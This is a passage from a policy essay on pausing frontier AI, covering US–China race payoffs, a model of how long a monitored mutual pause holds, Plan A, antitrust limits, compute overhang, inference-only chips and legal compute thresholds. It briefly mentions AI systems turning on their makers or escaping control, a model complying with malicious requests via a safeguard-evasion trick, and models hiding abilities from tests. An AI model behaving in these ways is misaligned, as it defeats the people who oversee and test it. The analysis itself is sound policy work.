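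If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that races alone takes all the control and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of 1 and 4, so the pattern matters more than the numbers. The first row below uses Gan's figures, and the other two change only the risks of racing.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races / both race | Both stop | Race alone | Both race | Stop alone | Best choice |
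|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 40% / 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Stop if the rival stops, otherwise race |
| 40% / 80% | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, so both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both stopped. Promises to stop don't help, because each country gains by breaking its own.

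Once the risk when only one country races passes 34%, a country does better if both stop than if it wins the race. Each country then has reason to stop as long as it is confident the other will too. In the bottom row, racing is so dangerous that a country should stop even if its rival doesn't.

People who disagree about racing are therefore often disagreeing about alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off on the country that owns them, whereas under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. An official who believes this belongs in one of the lower rows. One who thinks engineers can keep AI under control belongs in the top row and will think a unilateral stop gives the other side an advantage.

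### How far ahead the United States is

By most measurements, China's best models are six to eight months behind the best US models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

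In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and for a while America's lead seemed to have disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of software that users see. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, but Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 to use and Kimi K3 cost $11.91. Because most of the models completed the task, the experiment is better evidence about price than about which model is ahead.

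By late November, the gap between American and Chinese models looked wide again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, lists scores on a broad index of 65 for Anthropic's newest public model and 47 for the best Chinese model. It also reports that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting American chips abroad and American companies make their models harder to copy.

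The American lead in hardware is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted a slowdown. The White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race", and 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts." Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that China's national programmes aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, science and public services, and that its military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack.

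In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both countries were expressing concern about the technology, while El Financiero judged that neither seemed willing to slow down. These attitudes are compatible, as in the top row of the payoff table, where both countries would welcome a mutual stop but neither would stop first.

### The objection about China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that losing the lead could be a disaster even if AI stayed under human control. Within weeks, an army could deploy a model with a new skill, such as picking targets or finding software flaws. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. In China, AI could do the surveillance and repression that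 now require many willing people.

Anthropic also doubts that China would be careful if it took the lead. Only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In tests by CAISI, a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic gains commercially from restrictions on Chinese competitors, but this comparison comes from a government body. However, it measures misuse and provides little evidence about which country's models would be more likely to escape control.

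A treaty might not remove the danger. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) pointed out that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them. The paper used this example against a unilateral halt, but it is a better argument against a mutual halt without inspections, because the treaty was mutual and had no inspections. In Gan's example, a country that cheats undetected gets 3.2 and leaves its honest rival with 0.6. Even a government that would rather comply may cheat if it expects the other side to.

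### What the follower loses when the leader stops

One reply is that the United States can use part of its lead to work on safety and speed up again if China gets close. Dario Amodei accepts this in principle but says a slowdown limited to democracies can't set them back by more than their lead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would also give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

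But a lead over rivals improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. A government could avoid this by stating in advance how large a lead it needs and how it would measure that lead.

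A pause by the leader would also slow the follower. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. They train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. They also read published research, and spies may steal what isn't published. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

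Suppose copying American models saves Chinese companies six months. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for models to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead, but perhaps by less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its compute falls behind by less than a third of a step.

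The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign state, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Companies that slowed their research while hurrying to improve security might end up with a longer lead than if they had raced.

These replies depend on a counterfactual that nobody can observe. Tom's Hardware reports that several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Companies that could no longer copy would presumably put more into their own research, and a stolen model helps the thief whether or not its makers later pause. Still, contrary to the usual assumption, China probably would not continue at full speed past a paused United States for the first several months.

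The side that is behind may gain from a mutual stop, because it expects to lose the race otherwise. That gives China, which is behind, a reason to sign and the United States a reason to refuse. If China catches up, the incentives reverse. A deal seems most plausible when both governments fear losing, or when both fear AI more than they fear each other.

### How long a mutual pause could hold

Gan's paper is mainly about whether a mutual pause could survive cheating. In its model, two countries climb a scale of capability that covers the AI Futures Project's 18 months from automated coding to AI that beats top human experts. The follower's progress has two sources:

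follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month it closes a fraction δ of the gap, about 10.6% in the main example. When the leader halts, diffusion helps a great deal at first and then fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch with its own research. If that research runs at a constant speed a and the gap is G, the follower draws level after

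T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

In Gan's main example, which also lets research speed up over time, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated that, for them to fit, diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. The model therefore doesn't confirm that group's estimate of a year. Nobody has measured diffusion's share, but ChinaTalk's finding that China would be about twice as far behind without American help suggests that it is large.

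During a mutual pause the gap stays the same, but Gan assumes that both countries' computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to do it with. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 months if it waited two. The leader has the same amount of time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

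To deter cheating, inspectors need a good enough chance of finding it within that window. If they would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the window is w months, they catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, one who isn't gets 3.2, and a country that complies gets 2.5. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

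m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Countries will also accept only so much monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. The two limits meet when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the follower could catch up faster than that, the monitoring needed to deter it would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds. In the main example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

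Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to month 10.9. A verified promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research extends it to month 25.5, because the promise makes cooperation safer and therefore more attractive than cheating.

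The time limit gets shorter as the two countries become more alike.

| Rivals at the start of the pause | Window for a response | Last month the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, 81% of follower's progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| Six months apart, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 months | never |
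| Equal in both, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |

A follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0, because its own research doesn't slow as the gap closes. The monitoring needed is inversely proportional to this window, so deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much (12.0/4.4), which is more than either country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, so the agreement can start, but under Gan's formula it would last only about five months. The real rivals are far from this case because the United States has a 16-fold advantage in compute, and export controls that preserve that advantage would help a later agreement last.

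Deterrence would also offer limited protection. The minimum level of monitoring would make cheating a bad bet, but inspectors would catch only 32% of breakouts in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start, which again is more than the parties would pay for.

A different problem appears when Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoff table with the much larger ones from the rest of the model, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A country that caught its rival cheating would then rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, as in the bottom row of the table. Its threat to restart isn't credible, so inspections don't deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month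 10.4. Governments that are terrified of AI might therefore want a mutual pause more but have more trouble enforcing it.

In Gan's model, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a mutual pause of the same length. But Gan assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by some defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the risk is 94% after a unilateral pause and 99% in a race.

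The main example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In the simulation, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would be overtaken but would still reach the top of the scale first. So none of the dates is a forecast. The more durable result is that a frozen gap in capability doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of time to respond.

### Plan A, a proposed deal with China

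Gan presents this result as a test for Plan A, the best-developed proposal for a mutual slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* lays out the plan in a year-by-year scenario, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030.

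Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how two countries that don't trust each other could keep such a deal. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The planners think they could find 98.5% of those existing chips. The chips would go to data centres that both sides could inspect. Each government would still regulate its own companies, but the companies would have to publish their AI research. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could resume the race with years of extra computing power.

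Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the cheat in Gan's example secretly uses its whole national programme, whereas a cheat under Plan A would have only the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But Plan A also deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up with the leader, and Gan's model suggests that agreements between equals are harder to keep. The plan therefore relies heavily on inspectors finding almost all the chips.

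The plan also relies on the two governments settling their disputes, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes it for having no procedure for this. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a promising but risky discovery, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban it. Meanwhile, each can cripple the other's economy by triggering the destruction of data centres. The warning of a dangerous advance in AI might also be less clear than a missile launch detected by radar, because it could come from a panel of experts who disagree. The paper also raises the concern that governments would use the monitoring equipment to read what people ask their AI systems.

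One of the planners replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than an unrestricted race, and that Plan A would still work with stronger privacy rules. The planner conceded that there would be much less reason to expect China to want a deal if it caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The critic finds that quite likely, since China already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation and may not see itself as losing.

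Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners behind Plan A give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites individual estimates of 3–15%, and the planners' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. A plan can be worth recommending even if it is unlikely to happen, but Friedman is right that the scenario gives little guidance on how to get there. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which at least gives an American president a step to take before Beijing agrees.

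### Agreements between companies

Competing companies face the same dilemma as countries, and competition law makes it harder for them to escape. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal to limit output as harshly as price fixing, and they could see a joint promise to withhold better models as such a deal. Claiming that the agreement protects the public is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

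The law allows a company to decide independently to slow down, even if it hopes others will follow. Companies may also jointly ask the government to restrict all of them, and courts tend to treat shared safety standards more leniently than limits on what competitors sell.

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model. But even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

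Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to exchange safety findings, but probably not for them to agree to stop training.

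A company could also pledge to stop only if its main rivals do. If everyone keeps such pledges, nobody has to stop alone, and each company is choosing between a mutual stop and a race, with payoffs of 2.5 and 1.0 in Gan's example. The companies would need a trusted outsider to confirm that the others had stopped, since otherwise each would gain by pledging to stop and then continuing. The AI Futures Project thinks that risk assessments trusted by all the companies could let them slow down gradually, but calls this very fragile because any one company could restart the race.

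Deciding who has to join is difficult too. If the pledge requires every frontier company, Mark Zuckerberg can block it by refusing. If it requires only most of them, he can stay out and gain customers. A public offer to stop if competitors stop is also legally riskier than a decision to stop alone. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, for using an earnings call to invite its only rival to end a price war. The commission did not need to show that the rival had accepted.

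Companies can avoid most of these problems by asking for a legal limit that binds all of them, including any that would refuse a voluntary agreement. Each would then be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its competitors. This requires a government willing to impose the limit, and the White House was unwilling in September 2026.

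## What keeps advancing during a pause

A law that stopped large training runs at every company would prevent rivals from overtaking each other, but chipmakers would still make chips and researchers would still look for better training methods. When the law expired, a company could train a much stronger model than it could have when the law began. This build-up is called a compute overhang, and critics of pausing have raised it since 2023.

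### How fast an overhang could grow

Engineers combine the two sources of growth in a quantity they call effective compute:

E = H × A

H is the amount of hardware available for training, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how much capability developers get from each operation. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the operations, A triples, which has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

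Epoch AI estimates that annual sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will too. The usual estimate for algorithmic efficiency is that it improves about threefold a year. This comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months.

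Effective compute therefore grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year, and about 56-fold in two years. The two-year figure is quite uncertain, because Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives anything from 20-fold to about 175-fold. A 56-fold increase in effective compute also would not make a model 56 times as capable. If each clear step up in capability takes ten times as much effective compute, a 56-fold increase amounts to a little under two steps.

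A rule against large training runs does not directly affect either factor. But the 56-fold figure leaves out the rule's indirect effects, so it is an upper bound for most pause designs.

### Whether chips and algorithms would really keep their pace

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* describes the objection that a pause wouldn't slow hardware progress at all and might slow algorithmic progress very slightly. The claim about hardware was more plausible when AI relied on general progress in computing. AI companies now buy chips designed for AI, partly to train their next models, and would presumably order fewer if they couldn't train any. It's hard to say how many fewer, because they also need chips to serve customers. Models that reason at length or carry out long tasks often produce tens of thousands of tokens (pieces of text) per request, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*,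 while early chatbots rarely produced more than a few hundred.

If chip orders held steady instead of growing, the stock of chips would still reach 2.2 times its current size in two years, compared with 6.25 times if output kept growing at its previous rate. After years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the last year's chips make up 60% of the stock, so each further year at the same output adds that amount again.

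Whether algorithms would keep improving depends on how much researchers need large experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By his estimates, half could have been developed on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A ban on large training runs would hardly affect work on that scale. But this count treats minor tweaks and breakthroughs alike, and for the innovations that did need a lot of compute, the amount required doubled every year.

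In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how much each innovation improved efficiency. The important innovations they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, out of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' work implied for 2012 to 2023. They traced most of the gain they could account for to methods that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers limited to small experiments could still invent such methods, but might not recognise how much they would help larger models.

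A third paper, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), fitted data from four AI companies to two economic models. More research effort could make up for a shortage of compute in one model, but not in the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. The evidence is consistent with anything from a mild to a severe slowdown in algorithmic progress.

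In the table, "half speed" means algorithms become about 1.7 times as efficient each year, or three times as efficient after two years. The last column assumes companies use everything that has accumulated as soon as the pause ends, and that growth then returns to 7.5-fold a year.

| During a two-year pause | Hardware | Algorithms | Effective compute | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow as before | 6.25× | 9× | 56× | none |
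| Chip output stops growing | 2.2× | 9× | 20× | 6 months |
| No new training chips | 1× | 9× | 9× | 11 months |
| Chip output stops growing, algorithms at half speed | 2.2× | 3× | 6.6× | 13 months |
| No new training chips, algorithms at half speed | 1× | 3× | 3× | 17 months |

A two-year pause by companies doesn't delay dangerous AI at all in the top row, and delays it by 17 months in the bottom row. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, even a complete halt to chip production delays it by less than 12 months.

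A pause could make algorithms improve faster if it forbids only the largest training runs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that serving customers, safety work and capability research all compete for the same chips. Under such a rule, a company can move chips from the largest runs to thousands of smaller experiments, or to AI systems that do research, and 56-fold is then no longer an upper bound. The AI Futures Project has suggested a version of a pause that would prevent this by making companies use all their compute to run inference for outside customers.

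Stopping training would not freeze what AI can do, because finished models can also improve. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes ways to get frontier-level results from a model trained with less than 10^25 operations. Users can have the model reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem or use tools through added software. These methods get cheaper as the stock of chips grows. This progress is gradual and public, so it doesn't add to the sudden jump.

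### Whether progress would jump when the pause ended

Critics say a pause would replace gradual progress with one leap, skipping the intermediate models that engineers could have learned from. This objection is serious if the top row of the table is right, because a pause would then delay nothing and would deprive safety researchers of two years of steadily improving models to study.

But an overhang built from normal growth can at most cancel the delay from a pause, so it can't make a dangerous system arrive earlier than it would have without one. The leap would also take time. A training run like GPT-6 Astra's lasts for months, and most of the chips that accumulated during a pause would be in use by customers, who would object to losing them. Companies would also be trying untested methods at a scale nobody had attempted, and some runs would probably fail.

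There is little historical evidence for the leap. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for overhangs in other technologies and concluded that there were none. One reader replied that AI might be different, since progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited mainly by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not frontier development stops. That seems right about hardware, and it makes past technologies a poor guide to AI.

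The strength of the objection depends heavily on the pause's design. It is strongest against a short pause that covers only training. At the usual rate, effective compute would grow about 2.7-fold in six months. That is too little for a frightening leap, but enough for companies to get back on schedule with their next training run, so the pause would be nearly useless, though not especially dangerous. A training-only pause of several years would be more dangerous because the leap grows every year. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett feared that an indefinite pause would eventually collapse and release the whole overhang at once.

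The objection is much weaker against a pause that also limits the number of training chips, or against a deal like Plan A, whose parties would destroy their new data centres if the deal collapsed.

Governments could also limit how quickly developers use the accumulated compute. If each new model could use at most three times the effective compute of the last, developers would use up a 56-fold overhang in four models, or two years if training and studying each one took six months. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during those two years, so the limit would have to last longer. A regulator would also need a way to measure the efficiency of a company's methods as well as count its chips.

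A limit on spending helps somewhat less. Much of the growth in hardware comes from companies spending more, so a law or wary investors could hold the budget for a training run at its old level. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, the same budget would buy about twice the hardware after two years. If algorithms also kept improving at full speed, effective compute would still rise 18-fold. This is a third of the original increase, and nearly all of it comes from algorithms.

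### The hardwired pause

Some advocates would control hardware because people can copy ideas more easily than factories. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that "it is easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab." The most developed plan of this kind is the "hardwired pause", a ten-year conditional halt that more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed in a working paper in early October 2026. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday support it, and Holliday described it to Nautilus as a template that governments could adapt.

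Chipmakers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips. Meanwhile, inspectors would register existing training chips and check that nobody was using them for training. As the new chips became plentiful, owners would phase out the old ones. The public could use approved models throughout, and more cheaply if the new chips work as hoped.

Training chips and inference chips can differ because training requires more operations. To train a model, a chip runs data forward through the network, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and stores the new weights. Inference needs only the forward step. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training depends on, and its makers could also design it to run only models that had passed safety tests. The most extreme design builds the model's weights into the circuits, where nobody can change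 them.

A Toronto company, Taalas, already makes such a chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that the company's HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. The HC1 uses about 200 watts and needs no liquid cooling. Few buyers want a chip tied to one model while better models appear every few months. In an article for Mint, Fithian, Holliday and an economist at Berkeley point out that a pause would make these chips more attractive, because the models would stop changing.

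The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. It builds about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI Breakout Time: A Mechanism for an Enforceable AI Pause*, and the mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the Mint article. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory. Other chip production could continue, and If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* projects minimal impact on consumer hardware.

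Controlling chips that companies have already bought is considerably harder than tracking new production, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). David Krueger, a computer scientist who co-wrote the working paper, is more confident. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), he reports the team's estimate that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. Plan A expects 98.5% to be found, which would leave more than 15 times as many missing. Fithian is optimistic because chips are expensive and leave records when companies make them, sell them and deduct them from their taxes. Tracing chips through these records works best in countries whose tax records other governments can trust.

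### How long it could last

By one estimate, the pause could continue for a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training methods improve. Training a model well beyond GPT-6 Astra would now take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. This requirement helps protect the pause, and an example with 300,000 chips shows how quickly better training methods might weaken that protection.

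| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Chips needed now | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 300,000 | 33,000 | 1,200 | 5 |
| 1.7-fold | 300,000 | 100,000 | 19,000 | 1,200 |
| 1.2-fold | 300,000 | 208,000 | 121,000 | 48,000 |

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, no chip census could sustain a ten-year pause, because a cheat would eventually need only a handful of chips. If they improved 1.2-fold a year, a secret project would still need tens of thousands of chips. The extreme figures in the top row are almost certainly too pessimistic. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains appear mainly in large training runs, a cheat with few chips would benefit less from new methods, and a ban on large runs would make them harder to find. Still, the plan's success depends at least as much on slowing algorithms as on finding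 chips. Gan shows that when a pause lets computing capacity grow, each extra year shortens the time a secret project needs.

Inference-only chips don't prevent research on algorithms. Holliday points out that AI systems couldn't use them to train their own successors, which closes the most direct route to recursive self-improvement. But an approved model could spend ten years proposing better training methods, and someone with a small hidden cluster could test some of them. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore restricts certain research as well as training and chips. Enforcing the research restrictions is difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning everything that models read and write for signs of forbidden research, but inference takes relatively few chips, so inspectors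 would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster to be confident of catching it.

### What the plan would cost, and where it might fail

Krueger says the plan would not tank the American economy. The main reason to believe him is that inference, the part of AI that customers pay for, would continue. How much owners would lose on their existing chips depends on the speed of the phase-out, because most of the chips are new. At 2.5-fold annual growth, 84% of the world's AI computing power is less than two years old. If spending on chips has grown equally fast and a chip loses its value evenly over five years, scrapping every training chip on the first day would destroy about 78% of what their owners paid for them. Waiting two years would reduce the loss to about 40%, and waiting four years to about 7%. A slow phase-out is much cheaper, but inspectors would have to watch powerful training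 chips for most of the period in which algorithms were improving.

These sums leave out the replacement chips, the benefits of better models and the value investors have placed on companies whose plans depend on building those models. The Mint article raises another economic problem, which is that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists. If no new frontier models were allowed, nobody could enter the market with a better one, so governments might have to regulate prices or require the owners to license their models.

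Existing hardware also suggests some engineering difficulties. The HC1 holds a model with eight billion adjustable values, so a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips working together. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, but repairing or replacing the etched model itself requires a new chip, as the Finnish electronics magazine ETN warns in *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model two years into the pause, add-ons might not fix it, and factories would then have to make new chips.

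Chips that can load different models would avoid this problem, but they would be easier to misuse. In the later stages of training, a model uses inference to make many attempts at a task before the software adjusts it. A cheat could use a large stock of flexible inference chips for the attempts and a small hidden stock of training chips for the adjustments. The plan therefore depends on restricting chips to approved models, and the restriction would have to survive ten years of attempts to break it.

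Today's inference hardware is also less specialised than the plan requires. AI Central describes a trend towards splitting inference between two kinds of chip, one that processes the user's prompt and another that generates the answer. In the recent partnerships between chipmakers, the prompt usually goes to a general-purpose graphics processor, which can also train models. Designers would need a specialised chip for processing prompts before anyone could retire the old chips.

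Armies may be the hardest users to satisfy. ETN notes that a model fixed in hardware can't learn to recognise new targets, so defence ministries would probably ask to keep some training chips. Mint would already allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared and transparent work. A military exemption would be much more dangerous to the agreement, because secrecy is part of its purpose.

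The hardwired pause would also create an overhang when it ended. After ten years of making inference-only chips, factories could presumably convert some of their production lines to training chips. Making enough of these would take time, so training hardware would return more gradually than after a pause on training alone. But better algorithms would be available immediately. Even if their efficiency improved only 1.7-fold a year, they would be more than 240 times as efficient as when the pause began, so governments would need to agree in advance how quickly developers could adopt them.

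## Drawing a legal limit and checking that it is kept

A government that wants to stop training runs, chip production or research has to describe the forbidden activity in terms that an inspector can check. A law can limit the compute used in training, the finished model's capabilities or its uses, or it can define superintelligence and forbid it.

### What a law could forbid

Training compute is the easiest of these to measure. The total is

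C = N × s × t

where N is the number of chips, s is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. One of Nvidia's H100 chips manages roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them working for five months perform about 1.3 × 10^27. An inspector can do this sum from a company's plans before the run begins, without seeing the model or judging how clever it is.

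Proposed limits differ by up to a factor of 100. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, covers systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at 10^25, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid anything above 10^24.

All of these limits would cover some large but harmless models, such as a video generator. They would miss a dangerous model that is small and specialised, or one that learns its abilities by copying a stronger model's answers. They also get weaker every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples annually, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2025 would need only about 10^25 in 2027.

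Somebody therefore has to keep lowering the threshold, and legislators are reluctant to let a regulator do it. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but according to Biometric Update, it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. California's legislature similarly dropped a provision from its 2025 frontier AI bill that would have let the attorney general adjust definitions. This caution is understandable, since a regulator that can move the threshold can extend its own authority, but it means the limit will usually be out of date.

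A capability limit targets dangerous abilities directly. An inspector gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a test network, and compares the results with a threshold set in advance. S. 2938 includes both testing and a compute threshold, and the text on congress.wiki says that regulatory decisions should be based on the testing. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, so a model that fails already exists and could be stolen. A limit on hacking ability would also restrict tools that defenders use to find flaws in their own software, and the tests would miss abilities that nobody thought to check or that the model hides. METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed a research threshold, which suggests that arguments over a result could last a long time.

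A limit on use makes the same model legal for one job and illegal for another. For example, governments might let people write software with AI but forbid AI systems from running AI research. To check that the limit is kept, inspectors would have to read what people ask their models to do, or interview the staff. Ordinary programming looks a lot like AI research, so inspectors might suspect a bank that was improving its fraud detector and miss a laboratory that mislabelled its experiments.

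Measuring such uses is easier than banning them. A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have NIST, the federal standards institute, track how far AI is improving AI. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to the employees' letter of July 2026. The bill wouldn't impose any limits, but a later limit would need those measurements.

A legal definition of superintelligence describes what people fear, but inspectors would have nothing to measure until someone had built a superintelligent system. Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to overthrow a government. A company could also build systems that fall just short of the definition without breaking the law. The definition is probably most useful as a statement of the law's purpose, while regulators enforce limits on compute and capability day to day.

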